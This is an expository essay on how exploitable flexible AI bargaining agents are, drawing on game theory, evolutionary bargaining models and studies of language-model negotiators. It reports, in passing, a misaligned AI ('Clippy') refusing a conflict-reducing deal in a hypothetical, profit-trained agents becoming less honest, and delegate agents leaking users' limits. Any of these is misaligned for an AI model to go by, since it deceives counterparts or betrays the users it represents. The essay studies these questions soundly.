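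When the players honestly disagree about what is fair, both can be exploitable at once, each by its own standard. Suppose player 1 thinks (4,1) is fair, player 2 thinks (2,2) is fair, and they compromise by tossing a fair coin between the two. On average, player 1 gets 3 instead of the 4 it considers fair, while player 2 gets more than 1. Player 2 gets 1.5 instead of the 2 it considers fair, while player 1 gets more than 2. In every efficient outcome of this game, at least one player is exploited. Yudkowsky's proposed remedy, accepting unfair terms only when the player demanding them also loses, gives up some efficiency to avoid this.

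Fair points also appear in the training of language-model agents. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, penalise an agent based on the average amount that a set of adversarial opponents earn against it above a fair benchmark, which in negotiation is the payoff from a fair split.

We can apply the same idea to player 1, using player 2's payoff of 1 under B as the benchmark. A player 1 that yields to S scores 1, because player 2 gets 2. A player 1 that always plays B against the same opponent scores −1, because player 2 gets nothing. Breakdown therefore looks safer than an agreement on fair terms, which scores 0. Arumugam and colleagues include a separate penalty for breakdown in negotiation, with a weight of 1.8, compared with 3.0 for exploitability. Without such a penalty, an agent could improve its exploitability score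 by refusing to make deals with difficult opponents.

### When yielding beats refusing

Exploitability is hard to judge when a flexible player 1 yields to a player 2 that insists on S, and so gets 2 instead of nothing. Stastny and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate how a counterpart can exploit flexibility, but it is not obvious that player 1 did anything wrong.

In the equilibrium sense, player 1's policy is exploitable, because a player 2 that would otherwise have accepted B can gain 1 by insisting on S. But once player 2 insists and player 1 yields, neither can do better by changing policy alone, so the exploitability of that pair of policies is zero. In the fair-point sense, whether player 1's policy is exploitable depends on whether (2,2) was fair. In the incentive sense, it depends on whether player 2 would have made the same demand of a player 1 that never yields, which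 the encounter doesn't reveal.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose player 1 will meet agents from ten builders. Two builders are sincere egalitarians whose agents always insist on S. The other eight are strategic, and their agents accept B unless they know that player 1 will yield to S. Ignoring any rounds lost before agreement, player 1's payoffs per round are:

| Player 1's policy | Against each of 8 strategic agents | Against each of 2 egalitarian agents | Average |
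|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays B | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Yields to S, but the builders don't know | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Yields to S, and the builders know | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Yielding is never a mistake once player 2 has committed to S. It raises player 1's average from 3.2 to 3.6 by securing two deals that would otherwise have failed. But when the eight builders who would have accepted B learn that they can get S, they decide before play begins to demand it. Player 1 then gets 2 less in each of those eight games, and its average falls to 2.

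The result depends on the share s of counterparts who are sincere egalitarians, those who would insist on S regardless. Always playing B earns 4(1 − s) on average, while a policy that everyone knows will yield earns 2, so yielding is better when s > 1/2.

### Sincere and strategic demanders

Suppose player 1 meets two agents that play S in every round. One considers (2,2) fair and would play S against anyone. The other is a strategic demander that plays S because it expects player 1 to give way. Player 1 gets the same payoff from each, but a reputation for refusing would change only the strategic demander's behaviour.

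Player 1 cannot tell a strategic demander from a sincere one by watching, because both were certain to play S. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If player 1 initially thought a strategic demander four times as likely as a sincere one, it should still think so after twenty rounds.

This also makes a standard safeguard hard to apply. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. Defection is reasonably good evidence of that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but S is harder to interpret in the asymmetric game because a cooperative egalitarian would also play it.

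Player 1 could try to distinguish a sincere demander from a strategic one by holding out. Suppose the game lasts twenty rounds and player 1 plays B until it has met S in k rounds, then switches to S for good. A strategic demander that knows this can accept B throughout and earn 20, or insist on S and earn 2(20 − k). Insisting earns more whenever k is below 10, so player 1 must be ready to go through more than ten rounds of breakdown for the test to separate the two types. If k is 11 and player 2 turns out to be sincere, player 1 earns 18, when it could have earned 40 by yielding at once.

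Economists have long studied bargainers who imitate stubborn ones. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) summarises a model that Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000, in which each player privately knows whether it is committed to its demand and can build a reputation for being committed. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) calls the committed players obstinate and, as is standard in this literature, assumes that they always ask for the same price. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) calls them justified, which is closer to the sincere egalitarian. It also derives a condition that determines which side wins as the chance that either player is justified shrinks towards zero. So sincere demanders may matter a great deal even when they are very rare, because they make it worthwhile for others to imitate them.

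Evidence from outside the game might do better, such as how the agent behaves with the roles reversed. In player 1's position, a sincere egalitarian would still play S and take 2, whereas a strategic demander would rather insist on B and take 4. A strategic demander could fake sincerity by playing S, but it would give up 2 a round. The test doesn't work for an agent that only ever has one role, such as one that only buys.

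Another possibility is to inspect the agent itself. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) mentions interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as a way to verify commitments. It also mentions writing norms of impartiality into an externally auditable model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Records could also show whether player 2's builder examined player 1's policy before choosing a norm. If the builder did not, player 2's demand was not based on seeing that policy, though it could still have been based on a guess about what player 1 would accept.

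A strategic builder could train a sincerely egalitarian agent because it expects such agents to do well as player 2. Player 1 might then inspect the agent and correctly conclude that it believes in (2,2), without learning why it has that belief. Yudkowsky similarly worries that giving in to another agent's version of fairness encourages others to skew theirs. Exploitability in the incentive sense depends on whether anyone who shaped the demand was responding to the prospect that player 1 would yield.

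### Is exploitation only a heuristic?

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) objects to explaining an AI's bargaining by saying that it "doesn't want to be exploited". DiGiovanni considers the phrase a heuristic that explains nothing until someone specifies which commitments the agent could make and what it expects each to lead to.

DiGiovanni describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who each choose a program to bargain for them. Bob could avoid conflict by looking at Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice might write hers to demand more if Bob has looked, because looking suggests that he is willing to adjust. Looking would then probably get Bob a worse deal, while committing blindly might get him a better one but would risk conflict.

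Alternatively, Bob could use a program that makes its own demand first and lowers it if the two demands clash. For example, a norm-adaptive player 1 might begin with B and move to S after a clash. Alice then has a reason to demand more from any program of this kind, so Bob may decide not to use one solely because of what he expects Alice to do.

DiGiovanni also gives an example of the heuristic misleading someone. Suppose Alice offers Bob an arrangement that would make conflict less damaging to both of them. Someone who thinks Bob must always act as if he moved first might conclude that he should ignore the offer, since responding would mean moving second. But that argument doesn't show why learning about this offer would leave Bob worse off.

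A case in Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) supports the objection, because the agent in it does best by accepting some exploitation. The game is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice faces a driver who can predict her policy. A "normal" driver keeps going only if they predict that she will swerve, and a "crazy" driver always keeps going. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

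If the chance of a crazy driver is p, Alice earns −10p on average by never swerving. If she is willing to swerve, she earns −1, because the normal driver predicts this and keeps going too. She should therefore be willing to swerve whenever p is above one in ten. The normal driver then takes advantage of her, but she would lose more from crashes if she never swerved. The threshold is much lower than the threshold of one half in the asymmetric game because a crash is so much worse than giving way.

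Macé and colleagues also consider an Alice who has never thought of crazy drivers until she sees someone fail to swerve. A normal driver can exploit this by not swerving, which makes her consider that the driver might be crazy, so she swerves. A bargaining agent that adds a fairness norm to its set when it first meets someone insisting on it could be exploited in the same way. Macé and colleagues still think Alice should follow the plan she would have chosen at the outset had she known about both types of driver. In their view, a rule that lets her revise her plans only when nobody can exploit the revision puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

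The objection is persuasive against the fair-point sense when someone uses that sense as an explanation. Someone who knows that a deal falls short of somebody's fair point still doesn't know whether accepting it will have bad consequences. The objection also weakens the equilibrium sense as a prediction. DiGiovanni argues that bargainers will often commit while still unsure of each other's strategies, and a player 2 that doesn't know player 1 will yield may never take the available gain.

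The best reply is that the incentive sense already describes expected consequences. In the example with ten builders, "exploitable" is shorthand for the eight demands that change when player 1's flexibility becomes known, and we can calculate the loss. If each strategic builder learns of that flexibility with probability v, yielding gives player 1 an average payoff of 3.6 − 1.6v. Always playing B gives 3.2, so yielding is better only if v is below one quarter. Likewise, in DiGiovanni's explanation, Alice demands more because Bob's program will give way.

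The shorthand may still be worth keeping because *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation. An agent that deals with thousands of counterparts may be unable to work out how each concession will affect later demands, and a general reluctance to accept unfair terms could be a reasonable substitute for that calculation. DiGiovanni allows that a heuristic can capture something the explicit models omit, if there is some reason to trust it.

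That reason must include evidence that refusing changes what others demand. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni points out that a counterpart may avoid basing its policy on yours for the same reason you avoid basing yours on its policy. Suppose four of the eight strategic builders commit their agents to S without looking at player 1's policy. A player 1 that always plays B then reaches agreement with only four of the ten agents and averages 1.6, less than the 2 it would get by yielding to all of them.

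## Why accepting more norms invites harder demands

Once a counterpart has committed to S, player 1 does better by yielding. The case against flexibility therefore has to rest on demands that nobody would have made of a less flexible player 1. It needs four premises:

1. Player 1 settles for less with a counterpart that insists than with one that does not.
2. The counterpart knows this, or guesses it, before it settles on its own demand.
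3. The counterpart can keep insisting until player 1 gives way.
4. What it gains is worth any rounds it loses on the way.

If all four hold, a counterpart that would have accepted B will insist on S.

Adding a norm increases player 1's exposure only if the norm is better for player 2 than every norm already in the set. If player 1 accepts only the sum, player 2 can get no more than 1 by insisting. If player 1 also accepts the Nash welfare function, player 2 can hold out for the shared fair coin and average 1.5. Once player 1 also accepts the smaller-payoff function, player 2 can get 2. Each addition lets player 1 reach agreement with sincere followers of that norm, but a strategic player 2 will always insist on the accepted norm that gives it the most.

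### The most that a clash can pay

Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on what two agents with incompatible norms can earn together. Suppose player 1 follows norm w, player 2 follows norm w′, and each norm is an equilibrium when both players follow it.

Start from the equilibrium in which both follow w′. Player 1 cannot gain by leaving it alone, and one way to leave it is to play its policy for w, which produces the clash. So the clash pays player 1 no more than w′ does. Now start from the equilibrium in which both follow w. Player 2 cannot gain by switching to its policy for w′, and that switch produces the same clash. In symbols:

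V₁(clash) ≤ V₁(both follow w′)

V₂(clash) ≤ V₂(both follow w)

Each player gets at most what it would have got under the other player's norm. In the asymmetric game, if player 1's norm is to maximize the sum of the payoffs and player 2's is to maximize the smaller payoff, player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 gets at most 1.

Agents that play B and S get (0,0), well below this limit of (2,1). They could reach it by using a lottery that both can see, with a one-third chance each of B, S and breakdown. Player 1 would average (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2 and player 2 would average (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. Player 2 would have to cooperate by playing B whenever the lottery selects it. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents that can coordinate on such a policy could reach the limit against any willing opponent.

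Even (2,1) is wasteful, because always choosing S would double player 2's payoff without reducing player 1's. But this waste keeps (4,1) stable. If player 1's policy let player 2 get even 1.2 after a clash, a player 2 that was going to comply with B, for a payoff of 1, would do better by clashing.

The waste is smaller when the norms are closer together. Suppose both players accept a shared coin, but player 1 thinks it should select B with probability p and player 2 prefers a lower probability, q. The limit is then (2 + 2q, 2 − p). An efficient agreement that gave player 1 the same amount would give player 2 a payoff of 2 − q, so the waste is p − q. The lottery that reaches the limit includes breakdown with probability (p − q)/3. If p is 60% and q is 50%, breakdown one time in thirty is enough to remove the reward for insisting.

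### When each player follows the norm that favours the other

Stastny and colleagues state their inequality more strongly. In their version, a clash pays each player at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two norms. The two versions agree in the example above, because each player follows the norm it prefers and the other player's norm is therefore the one that pays it less. Without that condition, the stronger version can fail, as a game of Chicken shows:

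| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The outcomes (4,1) and (1,4) are both equilibria. Suppose one norm gives player 1 priority, another gives player 2 priority, and each player follows the norm that favours the other. Both yield, and each gets 2. This is more than 1, the lower of each player's payoffs under the two norms, so the stronger inequality is false here. The outcome is still inefficient, as the paper's setup requires, because choosing between (4,1) and (1,4) with a fair coin flip would give each player 2.5 on average.

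The weaker inequality still holds, since it allows each player up to 4. This may also help explain why one pairing of different norms did much better than the reverse pairing in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. If each agent in the better pairing followed the norm that favoured the other agent, a high score was consistent with equilibrium.

### When both sides punish

Stastny and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that agents in repeated games can follow their norms perfectly and still end up far below the limit. The proof uses very unforgiving policies. Each agent follows its own norm until its counterpart's action first differs from what that norm requires. From then on, it always plays the action that most restricts what its counterpart can earn. The most the counterpart can then earn is its minimax value.

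These policies are still optimal for their norms, because two agents that share a norm never start punishing. If the norms differ, one agent eventually sees an action it did not expect and starts to punish. The other now earns less than its own norm would have paid, so it must also meet an unexpected action at some point, and it starts to punish too. From some round t onwards, neither player i earns more than its minimax value:

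Vᵢ(from t onwards) ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) × min over a₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of rᵢ(a)

Here rᵢ is the payoff in one round, a₋ᵢ is the other player's action, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on a payoff one round later. The proof assumes that each norm has an optimal policy with no randomness, and that each player's minimax value is worse than what it gets under its preferred norm.

In the asymmetric game, the minimax values are 2 and 1 per round. These equal the limit on a clash, so the proposition adds little, although two punishing agents get zero. The proposition matters more if the players can do each other greater harm. If each has a third action, walking out, that gives both players nothing, both minimax values fall to zero. Two unforgiving agents with different norms then get nothing in every later round, while the limit on a clash is still (2,1).

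A builder does not have to choose such policies, and an agent that can reconsider has good reason to abandon them once its counterpart clearly will not give way. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) analyses a similar weakness in a model of decisions by consensus. Two members take turns to make proposals. If a proposal of size x passes, the proposer gains x and the responder loses x. The responder can veto the proposal, but loses c by doing so. Both members threaten to pass only empty proposals for ever if either deviates. With a discount factor of 0.8 and c = 0.5, this threat can make a responder tolerate demands of up to 0.9.

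But if proposers can moderate their demands during the punishment, a proposer can ask for 0.5, which the responder will accept, and both have abandoned the threat. The members can still agree on 0.5 in every round. Flexibility softens demands in this model, though here the flexible party is the one making the demand.

### What the limit leaves open

Stastny and colleagues conclude that a policy which reaches efficient agreements with followers of many norms "will cease to be in equilibrium", and is exploitable in that sense. A fully flexible policy is still part of one equilibrium, because when player 2 insists on S and a flexible player 1 yields, neither can gain by changing policy alone. This is the equilibrium that player 2 likes best. The outcome (4,1) is not stable if player 1 is flexible, because player 2 can always get more than 1 by insisting on S. The proof shows that this gain exists,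 but not how many counterparts will take it, or whether player 1 would lose more from their demands than it gains from agreements with sincere followers of other norms.

### How much flexibility is worth having

The choice between flexible and inflexible policies is also a matter of degree. In an invented example, an agent divides 100 points with each counterpart it meets and chooses the minimum it will accept. A share s of counterparts are strategic. They know this minimum and offer exactly that. The rest are sincere and follow norms that give the agent 50, 40 or 30 points, with equal probability. They reject any other division. If the two sides fail to agree, neither gets any points.

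| Minimum demand | Average from sincere counterparts | From strategic counterparts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 − 10s |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 + 10s |
| 50 | 16.7 | 50 | 16.7 + 33.3s |

The agent's best minimum is 30 when at most half of its counterparts are strategic, 40 when the strategic share is between half and about 57%, and 50 when it is higher. A minimum between two norms is never worth setting. With a minimum of 35, the agent would lose the sincere counterparts that offer 30, just as it would with 40, and would get less from the strategic ones.

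When exactly half of the counterparts are strategic, minimum demands of 30 and 40 both earn 35 on average. But an agent with a minimum of 30 always reaches agreement, while an agent with a minimum of 40 fails in one encounter out of six, leaving the counterpart with nothing. Because both policies earn the agent the same amount, its builder may have little reason to prefer the one that is better overall.

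An agent can also become less flexible while keeping every norm in its set. Stastny and colleagues point out that if an amTFT(W) agent favours its own preferred norm when it redraws after a clash, it is less robust against counterparts that favour the opposite norm.

The asymmetric game shows what happens next. Suppose both agents accept both norms, draw in every round until they match, and then keep to the norm they matched on for the rest of a twenty-round game. Each builder chooses between drawing evenly and drawing its own favourite 90% of the time. The expected totals are:

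| | Player 2 draws evenly | Player 2 favours S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 draws evenly** | 57, 28.5 | 41.8, 36.1 |
| **Player 1 favours B** | 72.2, 20.9 | 46.6, 23.3 |

If only player 1 favours its own norm, the agents match as quickly as when both draw evenly, but they settle on B nine times in ten. Player 2's best reply is to favour S. The agents are then equally likely to settle on either norm again, but they lose about four and a half rounds before they match, up from one.

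Each builder does better by favouring its own norm, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both favour their own norms than when neither does. Choosing how to be flexible is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the underlying asymmetric game is not.

### Alice's clause

So far, player 2 has needed to know something about player 1's policy but could not make its own demand depend on that policy. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni's Alice and Bob choose bargaining programs that can do this. Each program takes information about the other side's program as input, and determines what the agent will demand and what the agent will do if the talks fail. Each agent can verify which program the other has committed to.

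Let Bob be player 1 and Alice player 2, and suppose again that Bob is considering a program that moves from B to S after a clash. Alice could demand S from everyone, but she would then get nothing from a Bob who never lowers his demand. She does better with a clause that demands S only from programs that lower their demands after a clash, and accepts B from all others. These are the payoffs, Bob's first:

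| | Alice always accepts B | Alice always insists on S | Alice uses the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob never lowers his demand** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Bob lowers his demand after a clash** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets at least as much from the clause as from either simpler program. Bob gains 2 by being flexible if Alice insists unconditionally and loses 2 if she uses the clause. To maximize his average payoff, he should refuse to lower his demand whenever he thinks the clause is more likely than unconditional insistence. The chance that Alice would accept B from anyone doesn't affect his choice.

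Alice's other clause demands more if Bob looked at her program before choosing his own. It is cruder because it also applies if Bob looks and then refuses to adapt. DiGiovanni mentions that Alice might be able to detect directly whether Bob's choice of program depends on her demands. If she cannot write any clause of this sort, she can commit to a high demand as soon as she sees him look.

Bob and Alice may then each prefer to choose blindly. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how an agent might close its information channels to show that commitments made while they are closed cannot influence it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that when both agents do this, they are back in a game of Chicken where neither sees the other's move. Each agent has more reason to insist the more confident it is that the other will give way, and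 their expectations may not be consistent.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to reject an arrangement that would make conflict less damaging. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* gives an example in which a misaligned AI called Clippy faces an aligned AI called Friendly. They could agree to a procedure that replaces a damaging conflict with a series of gradually worse counteroffers. Clippy refuses because it is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and expects that Friendly would demand more if conflict became less damaging. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but to make the promise credible, it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is hard to verify.

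The argument applies to programs that simply lower their demands when those demands conflict with a counterpart's. DiGiovanni exempts renegotiation programs, because a counterpart that demands more from such a program disqualifies itself from the renegotiation.

### Does Alice know that Bob will yield?

Alice can use her clause only if she can recognise a flexible program. Language models already have some of this ability. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested whether models could predict the cooperative behaviour of more than 230 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that they could understand strategic code.

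*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in plain language instead of code. In each round, one player read the other's strategy, then either shared a sum equally or took all of it. A language model read both strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Nine strategies played every pairing. Two of them shared with everyone except the strategy that always took and the strategy that always shared. The strategy that always shared finished ahead of only the one that always took.

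Alice's clause is therefore practical even in ordinary prose. But Glass wrote the strategies for the tournament, so the result is weak evidence about how many builders would choose a clause like hers.

The same tournament included a strategy that protects generous players. It treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from anyone who would exploit such a player. With a sum of 60 and the diminishing returns that Glass assumed, losing one share hurts a player about five times as much as taking from one generous player helps it. Exploiting generous players is then worthwhile only if they outnumber their protectors by more than five to one. The argument from Alice's clause is weak here because it covers only two agents in isolation. A flexible agent may be safe if enough third parties can see who takes advantage of it.

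Counterparts may learn an agent's minimum demand even when its builder intends to keep it secret. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight language models negotiated refunds, bills and sales on behalf of simulated users. Depending on the model, they revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. In one billing dispute, the agent offered to settle for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145, and the other side paid $145.

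Liu also measured the effect of such a disclosure with a rule-based agent. The agent averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the user's limit and 1 is the best achievable deal. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the average fell to 0.00. This is close to a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the limit after the disclosure.

Real counterparts may not use what they know so well. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries, with one side knowing both parties' limits and the other knowing only a range. The informed side got between 28% and 42% of the gains in all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, although bargaining theory predicts that it will capture most of them. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious price, and the informed side conceded towards it. In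 the same study, training agents to earn more money made them stronger and less honest bargainers, so the weakness may not last once developers optimise for profit.

Newer models respond very differently to knowing both sides' exact values. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) compares buyers and sellers that had this information with others that knew only whether a profitable price existed. An even split scored 1, a 90–10 split 0.36, and no deal 0. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. In auctions where each agent submitted a single price, exact information led agents to demand more, and many profitable trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 64% of the available gains with full information, compared with 95% when it knew only how the traders ranked.

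Erdogan and colleagues gave the information to both sides, so their results don't isolate how an informed agent treats an uninformed one. But they suggest that the response to a known limit depends heavily on the model. A builder who expects their agent to face agents like Grok 4.7 has more reason to conceal or reduce its flexibility than one who expects it to face GPT-6 Sol.

Whether refusing helps Bob also depends on what Alice knows. In the illustration with 100 points, the strategic counterparts always knew the agent's minimum demand. Suppose instead that only some of them know it, and the rest assume it is 30 and commit to leaving the agent that much. An agent that raises its minimum to 40 or 50 then reaches no deal with the counterparts that assume 30. However many counterparts are strategic, 30 is the best minimum demand unless more than 60% of the strategic ones know the true minimum.

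### Can Alice hold out?

In the repeated game, Alice can test whether Bob is flexible by insisting on S. Suppose they play twenty rounds and a flexible Bob switches to S after Alice plays it once. If Alice accepts B throughout, she earns 20. If she plays S for two rounds and then returns to B unless Bob has switched, she earns 38 against a flexible Bob and 18 against a rigid one. The test is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that Bob is flexible is above 10%. She doesn't need access to his program or the ability to commit to S, because she can back down after two rounds.

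Games among language-model agents offer some evidence that pressing harder helps. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) studies a game of conquest in which players also make deals. Making one agent negotiate more aggressively raised its win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%. Opponents accepted its first proposals less often, but it still closed about 95% of its deals.

Commitment matters more when the two sides have only one chance. If Alice must choose S or B once and Bob is rigid, she loses the 1 she could have had if she insists on S. She should insist only if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to be flexible. The power to commit can also make her demands more extreme than the clause requires. In the model in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, players give up some of their payoff to commit to a share of the surplus, and incompatible commitments destroy the surplus. When the players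 meet only once, they never commit to less than the whole surplus. When they meet repeatedly and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, patient players can come close to the best joint outcome if they give up little enough to commit.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) analyses a proposer that is tempted to select the policies that suit it and a responder that sometimes has to decide without full information. If the responder could commit to rejecting proposals whenever it was uninformed, the proposer would moderate its proposals more often. In some examples, the commitment would make the proposer better off too, by curbing the proposer's temptation to ask for too much.

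## Which policies survive when flexible and inflexible bargainers meet

Builders of bargaining agents on both sides usually have to choose one policy for many negotiations. Refusing to yield works well while most counterparts are flexible, but as more builders choose it, their agents meet each other more often and get nothing when they do.

### When flexibility pays

In the asymmetric game, let an inflexible agent always play its own favourite, which is B for player 1 and S for player 2. A flexible agent gives way to an inflexible one, and two flexible agents toss a fair coin that both can see. Ignoring any rounds lost while the agents find out whom they are facing, the payoffs are:

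| | Player 2 inflexible | Player 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 inflexible** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If a share q of player 2s are inflexible, player 1 averages 4(1 − q) by being inflexible and 2q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − q, by being flexible. Flexibility is better when q is above one third. Player 2's payoffs are half of player 1's in the corresponding cells, so its threshold is also one third. The threshold was one half in the earlier example with ten builders because an agent known to be flexible got only 2 from everyone, whereas here a flexible player 1 averages 3 with a flexible player 2.

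The choice of policy has three equilibria. In one, player 1 is always inflexible and player 2 is always flexible, and in another the roles are reversed. In the third, each player is inflexible with probability 1/3, so in one meeting out of nine both are inflexible and the talks break down. In this equilibrium the players average 8/3 and 4/3, one ninth less than if both were always flexible.

Which equilibrium a population reaches depends on whether its agents keep to one role. If every agent plays both roles equally often and builders copy whichever policy earns the most, the population settles at one third inflexible, because flexible agents earn more when the inflexible share is above a third and inflexible agents earn more when it is below.

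If some builders make only player 1s and others only player 2s, that balance is unstable. A slight rise in the inflexible share among player 1s gives player 2s more reason to yield. As more of them yield, player 1s have more reason to insist, until every pair ends up at (4,1). If the rise begins among player 2s instead, every pair ends up at (2,2), so a small early lead can decide the terms for everyone.

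Making breakdown worse can help both sides. If each player loses 1 when talks fail, instead of getting zero, player 1 should be flexible when at least a quarter of player 2s are inflexible, and player 2 should be flexible when at least a fifth of player 1s are inflexible. In the mixed equilibrium, breakdown falls from one meeting in nine to one in twenty, and average payoffs rise to 2.75 for player 1 and 1.4 for player 2. The same effect underlies Clippy's worry in the previous section that a less damaging conflict would invite harder demands.

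### Fixed demands and adaptive ones

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997), the economist Tore Ellingsen studied the same choice when agents can demand any share of a pie. In his model, "obstinate" agents make the same demand whoever they meet. "Sophisticated" agents recognise the counterpart's policy and adapt to it, taking whatever an obstinate agent leaves and splitting the pie equally with each other. Policies that earn more become more common.

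When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. If all agents instead demand 70%, they get nothing from one another, so sophisticated agents can spread among them by accepting 30%. The two kinds earn the same once 60% of the population is sophisticated, when both average 42% of a pie. This mixture does not last, because a newcomer demanding 90% would average 54%, as sophisticated agents would accept the remaining 10%. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995) summed up the problem as "flexibility attracts greediness".

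Agents that insist on exactly half are harder to displace. They split equally with each other and with sophisticated agents, but an agent that demands more than half gets nothing from them. In a population of these two types, where a share r is sophisticated, a newcomer demanding a fraction d of the pie, with d above one half, averages dr, while everyone else gets one half. If r is below one half, even a newcomer demanding the whole pie does worse than the others. The stable populations in Ellingsen's model are therefore those in which more than half the agents insist on half and the rest are sophisticated.

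The sophisticated agents in these populations rely on the obstinate ones. Sophisticated agents would accept a greedy demand, and only the obstinate agents' refusals stop greedy agents from spreading. But when there are no greedy agents, obstinacy brings no advantage, because sophisticated and obstinate agents both earn exactly half.

Flexibility has an advantage when the size of the pie is uncertain. Ellingsen found that in sufficiently noisy environments, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some meetings end in conflict. In an invented example of how this can happen, the pie is 60 or 140 with equal probability, obstinate agents fix their demands before learning which, and each agent gets what it asked for if the demands add up to no more than the pie.

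In a population where everyone demands 50, half of the average pie, each agent averages only 25, because the demands clash whenever the pie is small. A sophisticated agent takes the remaining 10 or 90 and averages 50, so sophisticated agents spread. They in turn attract agents that demand 60, which get their 60 from a sophisticated agent even when it is the whole pie. The average payoffs are:

| | Against a demand of 60 | Against a sophisticated agent |
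|---|---|---|
| **Demands 60** | 30 | 60 |
| **Sophisticated** | 40 | 50 |

The population settles at half greedy and half flexible agents, with both kinds averaging 45. Neither kind can drive out the other, because greedy agents need flexible ones to exploit, and flexible agents do better than greedy ones against greedy opponents. No other fixed demand does as well against this mixture. In one meeting out of eight, two greedy agents face a small pie and neither gets anything.

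### How an equal split can collapse

Ellingsen's stability result for a pie of certain size covers small disturbances to a population already in the stable range. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, simulated continual small disturbances. Each of 100 agents used either one of eleven fixed demands, from nothing to the whole pie in steps of a tenth, or an adaptive policy like Ellingsen's. The agents met in random pairs for 50,000 rounds and occasionally copied policies that had earned more. At each update, an agent had a 1% chance of adopting a random policy instead.

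When agents could make only fixed demands, the equal split appeared quickly and persisted. Once the researchers added the adaptive policy, the equal split repeatedly collapsed. In one run, nearly all agents insisted on half until shortly before round 20,000, when many became adaptive. This shift was partly chance drift, since fair and adaptive agents earn the same when they interact. A brief appearance of agents demanding only a fifth also helped the adaptive policy spread, because adaptive agents could take the other four fifths.

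At about round 23,000, a few agents that demanded everything appeared by chance. They earned a great deal because so many adaptive agents were willing to accept nothing, and they spread until they had displaced both the fair and the adaptive agents. Then they had nobody left to agree with, and average payoffs fell close to zero. Disagreement remained common for almost 10,000 rounds. During the recovery, groups with matching demands formed, some asking for more than half and others for the remainder. Adaptive agents did well among them and returned, which brought back the greedy ones. The cycle ended only when agents insisting on half happened to take over again.

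Dawid and Dermietzel found that the damage depended strongly on how agents copied one another. When all agents updated together every 50 rounds and each imitated the best of five randomly chosen agents, demands deviated from an equal split by an average of 44%. When each agent could see all 100 agents, collapses were more frequent but much shorter, and the deviation fell to 7%. Average payoffs rose from 0.30 to 0.46, where 0.5 is perfect agreement. Letting agents update at different times reduced the deviation to 31% when they saw five agents, but increased it to 17% when they saw all 100. These results don't suggest a simple rule about the speed or timing of copying.

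The simulated adaptive agents will accept any terms, a weakness that a norm-adaptive policy need not share. If the adaptive agents in the same population of fair and adaptive agents refuse anything below 30%, a greedy newcomer can get at most 70% from them, so it earns more than half on average only if at least 71% of the population is adaptive. With a minimum of 40%, the figure is 83%. A population whose norms rule out very unequal terms can therefore contain many more flexible agents without giving greedy agents an advantage. The share of fair agents, who keep greedy demands in check, could still drift down, but it would have to fall much further before the equal split was in danger.

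### Imitating stubborn bargainers

Ellingsen's agents can recognise each other's policies. When agents cannot do this, a flexible agent can pretend to be inflexible, as the strategic demander did in the earlier discussion of exploitability. The standard account is Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000).

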